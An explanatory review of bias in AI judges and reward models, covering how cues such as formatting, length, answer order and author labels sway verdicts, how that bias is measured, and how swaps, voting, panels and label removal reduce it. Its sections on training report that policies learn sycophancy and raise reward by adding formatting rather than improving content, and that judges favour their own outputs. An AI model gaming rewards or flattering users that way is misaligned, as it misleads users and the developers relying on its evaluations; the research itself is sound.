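# Debiasing techniques for AI feedback and how much bias they remove

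## What is a biased AI judge, and how is the bias measured?

A language model that grades another language model's output is usually called a judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer gives it a question, one or more answers and instructions about what counts as good, and it returns a score or picks the best answer. Judges are used to rank systems on benchmarks and leaderboards, where paying people to read thousands of answers would be slow and expensive, and to provide training signals for new models.

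In both uses, the developer wants the verdict to depend on the answer's quality. Judges also respond to its length, its headings and bold type, whether it cites a book, whether it appears first, and which model supposedly wrote it. A cue is a feature like these that can sway a verdict but has no bearing on quality. A judge is biased when a cue systematically changes its verdicts while quality stays the same.

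### From a verdict to a trained model

AI judges can be generative or discriminative. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. A discriminative judge is a language model fine-tuned to turn a question and an answer into a single number. A judge can either score one answer alone or compare two and pick the better one. Scoring answers one at a time prevents bias from the order in which the judge sees them.

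The two formats can also give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks in both formats, 50 times each. The average scores of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, yet both judges kept picking winners in direct comparisons. A forced choice turns a near-tie into a win, and a cue can most easily change the result when the answers are nearly tied.

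Using a judge for training takes more steps. In the standard recipe described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a discriminative judge whose score predicts the winner. Finally, they adjust the policy, the model in training, so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In AI feedback, a judge makes the comparisons instead of people. According to the textbook, the attraction of AI feedback is scale, and its main risk is inherited bias.

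*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, describes how an AI judge's preference becomes a label. The judge first writes out its thoughts on two candidate summaries. The prompt then asks which is better, and the researchers take the probabilities the model gives to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one. A label of 0.6 against 0.4 holds more information than the winner alone. It can also hold more of the bias, because a biasing cue that moves the label from 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't change the winner.

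*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured such hidden shifts in eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option and no text. It tested the effects of citations, answer order, claims of majority support and emotional tone. With each one, a typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the winner on 19 to 24% of prompts. The winner changed about as often.

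Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm because a reward model fitted to many thousands of labels averages them out, but errors that consistently favor one direction remain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about human raters under stress. It is a hypothesis paper with no new rater data, but the same statistical reasoning applies to AI judges. If anything, the problem is worse when a single judge labels a whole dataset, because every label comes from the same rater.

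The lean can then grow when the policy trains against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism. Reward models usually assume that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Under the drift penalty, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

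π_base(answer) × exp(β × r(answer)),

where π_base is the starting model and β is the optimisation pressure (one divided by the weight of the penalty). An undesirable feature becomes more common exactly when it correlates, among the starting model's own answers, with that exponential weight.

For example, suppose a judge picks the bulleted answer in 55% of equal-quality pairs, five points more than an unbiased judge would. The reward model learns to score bulleted answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If half of the starting model's answers have bullets, and rewards are otherwise alike for both kinds, the ideal policy uses bullets in 73% of its answers at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10.

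Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of their test prompts, public reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. The researchers then sampled N answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, which applies the same pressure without any training. Agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. Their derivation assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, so real runs will deviate from it. They also see their analysis as support for using AI feedback to avoid human annotators' biases, but this only works if the AI judge neither shares those biases nor introduces new ones.

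A policy is especially likely to learn to raise its reward through formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) points out that adding lists and bold type is much easier than improving the content.

### Bias and error

Judges also make errors that are not caused by bias. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is the square root of 36?", with one answer that gives 6 and another that gives 7. A judge that picks 7 because it misses the mistake has made an ordinary error. If it instead picks 6, then switches to 7 when someone adds an invented textbook citation to the wrong answer, the switch shows bias, because the arithmetic in the answers has not changed.

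Some benchmarks mix biases with gaps in ability. CALM, the collection of tests that Lukassen and colleagues built on, lists "fallacy oversight", a failure to notice broken reasoning, among its biases. A more capable judge might notice the broken reasoning but might still favor answers because they contain citations.

The difference also affects what a trained model learns. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with rewards from various graders. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the student memorised that answer, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Patterns in a judge's errors did carry over. For example, one strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions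 it had not trained on, its student then refused to answer for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before.

The students also exaggerated their judges' biases. Another judge rejected 84% of one student's correct answers about the capitals of former states, against 46% for countries that still exist. After training, that student refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states and only 5% of those about existing countries. This bias is against a kind of question rather than a cue in the answer, but Yue and Vance also found that training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

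### Measuring the lean directly

The most direct measure uses pairs of equal quality. A researcher writes two versions of an answer that differ only in the cue, and the judge picks one or declares a tie. The signed bias score is

b = P(prefers the answer with the cue) − P(prefers the answer without it).

It runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no lean, and a negative score means that the judge punishes the cue. Ties count towards neither term, so a score of 0.4 can be a 70–30 split, or 40% wins for the cue with ties everywhere else. (It follows that extra ties alone can shrink b.)

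*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) computed this score for five judges released in 2024 and 2025. For Markdown formatting against plain prose, the scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. When one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, Llama scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was near zero and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. Correcting for "length bias" without checking the sign could therefore make a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 worse.

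This test assumes that the two answers in each formatting pair are equally good, but Markdown may really be easier to read. Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. This is thin evidence, though the gap is wide.

The effect of answer order needs a second measure, consistency under reordering. The researcher shows the judge a pair of answers, reverses their order, and counts how often the same answer wins both times. A judge that picks the first answer on half of the pairs and the second on the other half, whatever their content, has a signed score of zero but contradicts itself on every reversal. Soumik calls this inconsistency position sensitivity and distinguishes it from position bias. The five judges had position scores of at most 0.04 on identical answers, but some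 of them still reversed real verdicts when the order changed.

Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, because judges do not always repeat themselves. Lukassen and colleagues handle this by sending every original prompt twice. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that survive plain repetition, and their robustness rate is the share that survive the cue. The difference is the excess:

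excess = consistency rate − robustness rate.

The excess for answer order was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points for GPT-4o, the two older judges in the test, and at most 6 points for five judges from 2026. So position bias, the best-known bias, has mostly disappeared from the newest generative judges.

### JudgeBiasBench

Equal-quality pairs reveal a preference, but not how often that preference produces a wrong verdict. For that, one answer has to be better, and the cue has to work against it. Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench on this plan, and their measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

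sensitivity rate = (verdicts right without the cue and wrong with it) ÷ (verdicts right without the cue).

Dividing by the number of verdicts that were initially correct keeps the judge's original errors out of the bias measurement.

They drew 500 human-labelled pairs of answers for each of twelve cues from a public dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference. Seven cues concern the wording or look of an answer: length, citations, attractive formatting, confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one while changing as little else as possible. Two cues are placed outside the answers: a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, and a "wait, let me think" phrase between the two answers, which makes the second look like a considered revision. The position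 test moves the better answer from first place to second. The gender and race tests put a statement of identity in front of the better answer.

Rewriting an answer can change whether it deserves to win. Zhou and colleagues found one such case in their training data, which they built in a similar way: the "prettier" version of a bad answer became a useful guide and was the better answer. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro reread the benchmark's rewritten and identity-marked pairs, and kept only those where its choice still matched the human label. This left 4,504 pairs. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 100 rewrites and found that 95 contained the intended cue and 97 preserved the quality order.

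Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative and 7 discriminative judges. The discriminative judges score each answer separately, so three of the cues do not apply to them and they were tested on a total of 3,004 pairs. The table shows a selection of the results. Net loss is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the cues are added.

| Judge (release year) | Type | Accuracy without cues | Sensitivity rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
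|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | generative | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | discriminative | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | generative | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (2025) | generative | 80.4% | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | generative | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 |
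| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 (2025) | discriminative | 79.3% | 26.6% | 639 | 182 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) | generative | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (2024) | generative | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | 20.0 |

Of the 18 judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest sensitivity rate, and Prometheus-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, had the highest. All 18 are well over a year old, so the range is better evidence of how widely judges differ than of how the best current judges perform.

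The averages cover a wide range of results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 1.7% of its correct verdicts to concrete detail and 22.1% to attractive formatting. Accuracy is also a poor guide to sensitivity. One reward model in the full set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, is almost exactly as accurate as the Skywork model on pairs without cues but has twice its sensitivity rate.

### How much of this is instability?

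Cues meant to mislead Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 384 of its 3,777 right verdicts wrong, a rate of 10.2%, but they also turned 291 of its 727 wrong verdicts right, or 40%. The net loss is 93 verdicts out of 4,504, about 2 points of accuracy. A strong, uniform pull towards the worse answer would not correct so many errors, so the changed verdicts look more like close calls that any disturbance can tip either way.

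AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the model version, set the sampling temperature to zero (which is supposed to make output repeatable) and judged identical inputs ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10%. Yagubyan reports an average of 13.6%, but used a higher temperature and closely matched answers, and randomized the answer order on each trial, so that figure includes some position bias.

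Noise of this size is enough to produce an apparent bias. In the repeat test by Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on everyday prompts when it was rerun with nothing changed, and it was right 72% of the time. With no cue, flips should go equally often in each direction, so about 4.65% of all verdicts should go from right to wrong. Dividing that by the 72% of verdicts that were right gives a sensitivity rate of about 6.5%, even though there was no cue.

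Zhou and colleagues checked whether the flips in each direction balance out. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the imbalance is too large to be explained by chance, so at least some of the flips reflect bias rather than noise. For the Skywork model in the table, the imbalance could be due to chance (p = 0.056). JudgeBiasBench has no repeat runs, so we can't tell how much of the 10.2% is bias and how much is noise.

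The net loss can understate the true bias, because some of the flips from wrong to right are probably bias too. A judge that distrusts citations will look better when the worse answer has one. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a typical typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and fell to 41% when the better answer had it. JudgeBiasBench can't be used to detect this kind of bias because it puts its stylistic cues only on the worse answer. Its filter may also make judges look better, since it keeps the rewritten pairs that a strong judge still gets right, and other judges may find those easier too.

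A judge may also react to any edit at all, an instability that repetition does not catch. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) controls for this by making 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text, then checks whether the targeted change flips more decisions than they do. Lukassen and colleagues used a neutral note for the same purpose, and found that telling typed decision models that an assistant was, say, a woman or a refugee changed no more verdicts than telling them it was a software engineer. The gender and race tests in JudgeBiasBench lack a neutral comparison, so their high rates for some reward models (up to 55% for race) may partly reflect sensitivity to any edit.

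### The share of bias removed

Most claims about a correction come down to one number:

share removed = 1 − (bias after ÷ bias before).

The percentage of bias removed is informative when the baseline score is large, as when a score falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and loses half its bias, but it can be nearly meaningless when the baseline is small. GPT-4o's length score of −0.04 comes from 50 pairs, so it reflects a difference of two verdicts, and changing one verdict to a tie could count as removing half the bias. If the score moved to +0.04 instead, the formula would give 200% with the signs left in and 0% without them. On 50 pairs, a judge with no bias that never declared a tie would score outside ±0.28 by chance about one time in twenty.

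Noise also distorts larger baselines. Researchers tend to correct the cue that looks worst, and it may have looked worst partly by luck. In that case, a second measurement would come out lower even without a correction, so the correction looks more effective than it is. Instability makes a correction look less effective, because it creates a minimum sensitivity rate that no correction for a cue can lower. If a judge's minimum is 6.5% and its rate falls from 12% to 9%, the formula gives a reduction in bias of a quarter. Subtracting the minimum from both rates gives a reduction of a little over half.

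## Does swapping the order of answers or their author labels cancel the bias?

The most common correction for a judge's bias is the position swap. The evaluator shows the judge a pair of answers, then the same pair in reverse order, and combines the two verdicts. This doubles the number of judgments but requires no human labels or access to the judge's internals. Swapping can cancel only a bias toward a position. A preference for bold type favors the same answer in both orders, so the swap doesn't remove it.

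### Averaging and the tie rule

Suppose two things determine a judge's choice between answers A and B, and they add up on the log-odds scale, where the score is the logarithm of P(A wins) ÷ P(B wins). A is better by 0.4, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.6:

A first: 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

B first: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

average: (1.0 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.4

The judge picks A with a probability of 73% when A comes first and 45% when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives back the true advantage of 0.4, a probability of 60%. (Averaging the two probabilities directly gives 59%.)

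The tie rule uses only the winner from each order, so an answer that wins in both orders wins the pair, and any other result is a tie. Here each answer wins when it comes first, so the pair is a tie and the judge's real preference for A is lost. If the judge always picks the answer to which it gives the higher probability, every pair with a quality advantage smaller than 0.6 becomes a tie. If the judge instead samples its verdicts from the probabilities, this pair would be a tie 52% of the time, a win for A 33% of the time and a win for B 15% of the time.

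Averaging is therefore the better rule when the judge reports probabilities or scores. When the judge reports only a winner, as many generative judges do, one vote for each answer averages to a tie, so both rules give the same result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, uses the tie rule for all its pairwise comparisons.

Averaging also assumes that both answers gain equally from being placed first. If the bonus were 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the average would be 0.6 instead of 0.4.

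Showing each pair only once, in random order, takes fewer judgments. Over thousands of pairs the bonus helps both sides equally, although every verdict still contains it. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines an accuracy for each approach. Strict accuracy counts a pair as right only if the judge picks the human choice in both orders, while lenient accuracy uses one of the two verdicts at random. In the example above, a judge that always picks its likelier answer gets a strict accuracy of zero and a lenient accuracy of 50%.

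Wei and colleagues also separate position bias from random flips. If a judge reverses its verdicts at random with probability q, then

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − q) ÷ (1 − 2q).

When position bias is measured as the difference in accuracy between the two orders, random flips in a judge's verdicts make the bias look smaller than it is. If each verdict has a 10% chance of flipping (q = 10%), a true gap of 20 points shows up as 16. Under the tie rule, random flips instead make a judge look more sensitive to order than it is. At the same flip rate, a judge with no position bias would still contradict itself on 18% of swapped pairs.

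Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from answer order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options in a rubric can also sway a judge. It averaged scores over shuffled options, much like averaging over swapped answers.

### Soumik's comparison of nine strategies

Soumik ran the largest side-by-side test of the swap, using the five judges described earlier with nine strategies: a bare prompt (the baseline), a position swap with the tie rule, a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, three votes from one judge at different temperatures, votes from several model families, and two combinations. The cheaper combination asks for rubric scores and reasoning in a single prompt and runs that prompt with the answers in both orders.

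Soumik used 400 answer pairs from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions with human preferences, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The bias scores given earlier came from another 375 controlled pairs, and were close to zero for position and usually much higher for formatting.

The table gives agreement with the human labels, in percent, with MT-Bench before the slash and LLMBar after it.

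| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
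| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Swapping alone raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points and lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The tie rule explains why swapping looks helpful on one benchmark and harmful on the other.

Soumik counts a verdict as right only if it matches the human label exactly, including ties. Under the tie rule, a verdict can only stay the same or become a tie, so apart from noise between calls, every gain must come from pairs that people also called ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. Four of the five judges called only 3 or 4% ties at baseline, and swapping raised that to between 13 and 21%. The gain on MT-Bench therefore doesn't show whether swapping helps a judge pick winners. On LLMBar, every pair has a clear winner, so a tie is always wrong and swapping could only lower accuracy.

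The LLMBar losses are less serious than they look, because swapping also turned some wrong verdicts into ties, which earned no points. If each tie earned half a point, the swapped score would equal the average accuracy of the two orders.

With the combined prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points on MT-Bench and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost half a point. Much of Claude's gain came from the reasoning, which added about 7 points without any swap. On LLMBar, Claude gained 13 points from reasoning alone but only 4 from the combined prompt.

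Soumik argues that the richer prompt makes verdicts more consistent between the two orders, so fewer pairs end in a tie. This happened only for Claude, whose ties fell from 33% with the plain swap to 12% with the combined prompt. According to the paper's own counts, GPT-4o had the same number of ties with both methods, and the other three judges had more with the combined prompt.

With 400 pairs, the study can reliably detect differences of about 4 or 5 points, so the smaller gains could be noise. Five of the MT-Bench gains were significant before Soumik corrected for making 20 comparisons. Soumik reports in some places that three remained significant after the correction, and in others that two did. Both counts include the gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the combined prompt, but only the count of three includes Claude's gain from reasoning alone. The counts probably differ because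 the paper uses two tests. Claude's reasoning gain has p = 0.0009 in a regression, which is significant after the correction, and p = 0.004 in a simpler paired test, which is not.

The first version of the paper confused an answer's position with its length, a mistake that swapping should prevent. In the length test, the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs and second in the other 16, but the original analysis scored the answers by position instead of length. The revised version tracks the longer answer in either position. It also adds a copy of every formatting pair with the order swapped, because the Markdown answer had always come first. One of the revised paper's main claims is still that all the judges prefer the shorter answer, although its corrected scores show that three of the five prefer the longer one.

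As expected for a bias that travels with the answer, swapping did little about formatting. It changed the style scores by at most 0.06.

### Identical, close and clear-cut pairs

Soumik's position scores suggest that answer order hardly matters any more, but other studies from 2026, which mostly use different pairs of answers, still find large effects.

A judge can call a tie on Soumik's identical answers because the texts match, even if it favours one slot when the texts differ. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on real MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first slot's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no position bias on Soumik's identical answers.

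An average can also hide order effects that point in opposite directions. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini did not clearly favor either position overall, with the first answer winning most trials on 17 of 29 questions. But 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant position effect.

Order can also interact with other cues. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) study how judges respond to citations in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. As a control, they ran 1,600 comparisons of identical answers without citations to separate a general order bias from one that depends on an answer showing citations.

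When two answers are different but about equally good, their order can decide half of the verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, each held to about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges picked the better of two summaries, with no ties allowed. Reversing the order changed the winner on 24% of pairs for the steadiest judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

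The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary printed next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. A position bias measured with one prompt template may therefore reverse with another.

Zarei and colleagues then let the judges answer "equal" and made them assess the summaries criterion by criterion before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65%. When the judges had to pick a winner, the choices that stayed the same after the swap rarely contradicted one another. Among sets of three summaries with a consistent winner in every pairing, at most 1.7% formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). But in the worst settings, the swap left fewer than 165 of the 800 sets with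 a consistent winner in every pairing.

*BayesJudge* (2026) reports an even more lopsided case, also on summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples, choosing the second slot in both orders on 794 of them and the first slot in both orders on one. Norman and colleagues measured a deviation of only 4.1 points for the same model on MT-Bench, which again suggests that position bias depends on the combination of judge, task and prompt.

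Order matters less when one answer is clearly better, but it still matters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that reversing the answers in LLMBar changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts and 32% of those from the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the effect of the quality gap using 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the quarter with the largest gaps.

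This helps people who use judges to rank systems. Rankings usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the reward-model formula given earlier but replaces the reward with a strength θ for each text or system.

Reversing one verdict changes the model's log-likelihood by the gap between the two texts, |θᵢ − θⱼ|. If the texts are nearly equal, the model assigns the two verdicts nearly equal probabilities, so a reversal hardly moves the ranking. A reversal on a pair with a large gap is strong evidence of an error and does move the ranking.

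In Brocai and Becker's study, the weakest judge, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the readability pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the rankings derived from their verdicts were about equally close to the teachers' ranking, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across six judges and two datasets, consistency on large-gap pairs predicted ranking quality very well (a correlation of 0.90). Overall consistency was a weaker predictor (0.56), and with only 12 data points that correlation could be due to chance.

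A tie on a close pair does little harm when hundreds of other comparisons determine the ranking. It does more harm on a leaderboard where the top systems are nearly equal, as Brocai and Becker point out. It also matters when each verdict is a training label, because the tie rule discards a weak but real preference that averaging would keep as a label of 0.59 against 0.41. Zhao and colleagues similarly treat a tie between equivalent answers as correct, but a tie on a pair where people agree which answer is better as a loss of resolution.

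### Do more votes help?

Asking the same judge again with the answers in the same order does not cancel position bias. In the worked example, the judge picks A 73% of the time when A comes first, and the majority of five independent votes would pick A 88% of the time. When B comes first, taking the majority of five votes would lower A's chances from 45% to 41%. More votes make the verdict more repeatable but move it further from the true preference, which is 60% for A. In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had test–retest reliabilities above 0.95 but also the two largest position biases.

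Repeated votes from the same judge are not independent either. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge several times and measured how strongly its errors correlated. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges, so a second vote mostly repeats the first. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but it is a poor test of voting because its single-vote accuracy was below chance.

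Panels of different models ought to do better, since different developers' models might make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put this to the test with nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

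effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, against 71.8% for its best member. On two related datasets, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. A panel still has some use, because an evaluator without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on their own, so using the panel was safer than picking one at random.

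Other studies are consistent with this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors that a different type of judge had made. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats agreement between judges as weak evidence when the judges tend to miss the same false claims, and checks the riskiest approvals against outside evidence.

A panel reduces a bias when its judges lean in different directions. Soumik's five judges disagree about length, and averaging their scores would leave a length bias of about 0.18. All five prefer Markdown, so averaging would leave a style bias of about 0.53, higher than Llama's alone.

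### Removing and falsifying author labels

A judge may also have information, correct or not, about who wrote an answer. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models select text instead of writing it. From a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, each of ten models chose the 20 it considered most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

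Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

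They then tested the effect of labels. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored about equally. The judge saw each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", one of which was false. Over 4,800 evaluations, the "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The selection's true source changed the average by only 0.02 points.

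Six of the ten judges raised scores for "own" labels and lowered them for "other" labels. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" labels, GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other" labels, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them for both.

Since true and false labels had the same effect, an evaluator could score each selection under both labels and average the scores, as in a position swap. This would make comparisons fair but would not restore the unlabelled scores. One Qwen judge added 0.13 points for "own" and subtracted 0.52 for "other", so its averages would be about 0.2 points below its unlabelled scores. Removing the label avoids this and requires only one score per selection.

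Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test on 90 research proposals written by the same models. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Author labels can also be introduced by accident, for example through filenames. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to score the writing quality of four human-written texts from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, with names such as "Document.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Across 10,944 scores, filenames that named an AI model lowered the scores given by GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.09 points and those given by Gemini 4 Argon by 0.20, compared with neutral or "Sergey" filenames. They raised the scores given by Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.12.

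These averages are small, but the effects on some individual texts were much larger. Crediting Claude instead of a rival model lowered Sonnet's score for an article about chess by 0.49 points and raised its score for an economics exam answer by 0.75. The average effect across the four texts was only −0.10.

A second experiment used 90 texts by AI models, eight filenames and 25,920 scores. Popov split the variance caused by labels into a part that was constant across texts and a part that depended on the text. The constant part was 64% for Sol, 63% for Argon and 18% for Sonnet. Subtracting each label's average effect would therefore leave 82% of the label-related variance in Sonnet's scores. Removing the filename would remove both parts.

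The effect of an author label also depends on how the judge receives it. When Popov put the filename in the prompt, a "Claude" label raised Sonnet's average score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. The same label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 when the judge opened an uploaded file instead.

### Authorship without a name

Removing the name does not necessarily hide the author. Chae and colleagues used a simple classifier that compares each selection of text with the most similar ones. It identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The models had not written any of the text, so their choice of content was enough to identify them. Normal answers contain many more clues, and Popov lists hidden watermarks, favorite words and cadence as clues that remain after the metadata is removed.

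Judges don't always use the clues that a classifier can, and those in the selection experiment showed no self-preference without labels. Popov, using full texts, did find it in two of three judges. Under a neutral filename, Gemini 4 Argon scored texts by its own model family 0.55 points higher than its general severity and the quality of the texts would predict. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. Labeling such texts with the judge's own name instead of a rival's raised the score by only 0.16 points for Argon and 0.02 for the other two. Most of the self-preference was therefore a response to the text itself, which removing a label can't prevent.

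This does not prove that the judges recognized their own writing. A model may favor the same qualities when it judges as when it writes. Either way, an evaluator has to change the text or the comparison to reduce the bias. Chae and colleagues had a model outside the panel rewrite all the research proposals in a uniform style before judging, which removes some clues but risks altering the content. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* compares only answers generated by the same model, so self-preference does not favor one answer over another.

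### Swapping source labels, and training on the swaps

Some labels contain information that a judge should use. For example, a fact-checking system may see sources labelled as high-trust or low-trust, and it can reasonably be less confident when its sources are poor. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* that such labels should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search for more evidence, but that the evidence alone should determine the verdict.

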